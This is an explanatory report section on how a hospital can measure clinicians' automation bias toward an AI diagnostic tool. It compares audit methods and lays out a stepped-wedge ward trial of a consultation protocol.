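
Doctors on ward A always tell good advice from bad. Doctors on ward B accept nine in ten recommendations, right or wrong, and doctors on ward C accept every error while rejecting ten sound recommendations. A manager who saw only the last column would think the three wards were equally good.

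The overall acceptance rate is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is the share of advice that is right, *a* is the share of right advice that clinicians accept, and *b* is the share of wrong advice that they accept. A hospital needs to know *b* to measure automation bias. But if *q* is 0.9 and the overall acceptance rate is 90%, *b* could be anything from 0 to 1.

### What a hospital can measure

The following measures have different weaknesses, so a hospital would do best to use several.

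| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of advice later judged wrong | Review consultations once the diagnosis is clear | Wrong advice is rare, so the numbers are small |
| Overrides later judged right | Review cases where the clinician rejected the advice | Leaves out wrong advice that clinicians accepted |
| Time spent checking | Compare the time of the AI's answer with the time of the next order | An interruption looks like a careful check |
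| Seeded-error audit | Give clinicians simulated cases with planted errors | Clinicians may take more care in a test |
| Incident reports | Ask staff to report harm and near misses | Staff report only what they notice |

If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a hospital that reviews 200 consultations will find about 20 wrong answers. If clinicians accepted ten of them, the true value of *b* could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Reviewers may also disagree about which answers were wrong. When two physicians rated the same Penda visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, so at least two people should judge each case.

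A seeded-error audit produces more data. If 60 doctors each work through simulated cases that include two planted errors, the hospital gets 120 responses to wrong advice in one round. It could show each doctor her own results, as Penda did, but score her responses to right and wrong advice separately, so that she couldn't improve her results simply by accepting everything.

Time is harder to interpret. In the coaching study by Korom and colleagues, visits with few AI assessments took about as long with the tool as without it, but as the number of assessments grew, visits with the tool took increasingly longer. This suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to alerts. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. A hospital could look for suspiciously quick decisions, such as a prescription two seconds after the AI's answer, but a doctor who had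 already examined the patient might reasonably be that fast.

Most problems don't appear in incident reports. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten-week coaching study, which covered almost 40,000 visits, and reviewers concluded that the AI's advice hadn't actively caused harm in any of the 12 cases. Yet physicians who reviewed records from the earlier version of the tool found harmful advice in about one in 13 encounters.

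Guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommends recording AI problems in a hospital's existing incident system. Its examples are all faults in the tool: unsafe recommendations, much worse performance after an update, and biased outputs. A hospital could add the categories "clinician accepted wrong advice" and "expected alert did not appear" to its incident form.

### A ward-by-ward trial

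A hospital that introduces a consultation protocol everywhere on the same day can only compare its results with earlier ones. If clinicians then accept wrong advice less often, the reason might be the protocol, a new version of the model or growing experience with AI. Penda had this problem when it improved its software just before the coaching began.

A stepped-wedge trial, which introduces the protocol to one group of wards at a time in random order, largely solves the problem. Suppose a hospital has eight wards with 15 doctors each, all already using the same AI tool.

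| Wards | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Usual practice | Protocol | Protocol | Protocol | Protocol |
| 3 and 4 | Usual practice | Usual practice | Protocol | Protocol | Protocol |
| 5 and 6 | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Protocol | Protocol |
| 7 and 8 | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Protocol |

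From month 3 to month 8, some wards have the protocol and others don't. If the vendor updates the model in month 5, the update affects both groups, so researchers can separate its effect from the protocol's.

Every two months, each doctor would spend half an hour on six new simulated cases, four with right advice and two with wrong advice. The main outcome would be how often doctors accept wrong advice, and researchers would also report how often doctors accept right advice. Over ten months, the trial would collect 1,200 responses to wrong advice and take 300 hours of doctors' time. If the protocol cut acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 35%, the trial would have a little over an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming that responses vary independently. Doctors on the same ward probably influence each other, so a real trial would need to be somewhat larger.

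Researchers should also use the tool's log and the patient record to measure how often doctors write down their own view before asking the AI. If only 30% do so, a disappointing result might mean that most doctors ignored the protocol. The main comparison should still include the doctors who ignored it, because those who follow a new rule willingly may have been more careful from the start.

Staff who move between wards are a practical problem, because a resident who learned the protocol on ward 1 would probably keep using it on ward 7. The groups also mixed in the Kenyan trial, where clinicians from both groups saw the same patient in 306 encounters and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the AI. The hospital could keep residents on one ward for the whole trial or, if that is impossible, choose wards whose doctors rarely move.

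In each period, the hospital could anonymously survey doctors about whether they had consulted a personal app instead of the approved tool, since a protocol that takes extra time might encourage this. The hospital should also decide in advance what results would make it abandon the protocol, such as doctors' acceptance of correct advice falling as much as their acceptance of wrong advice.
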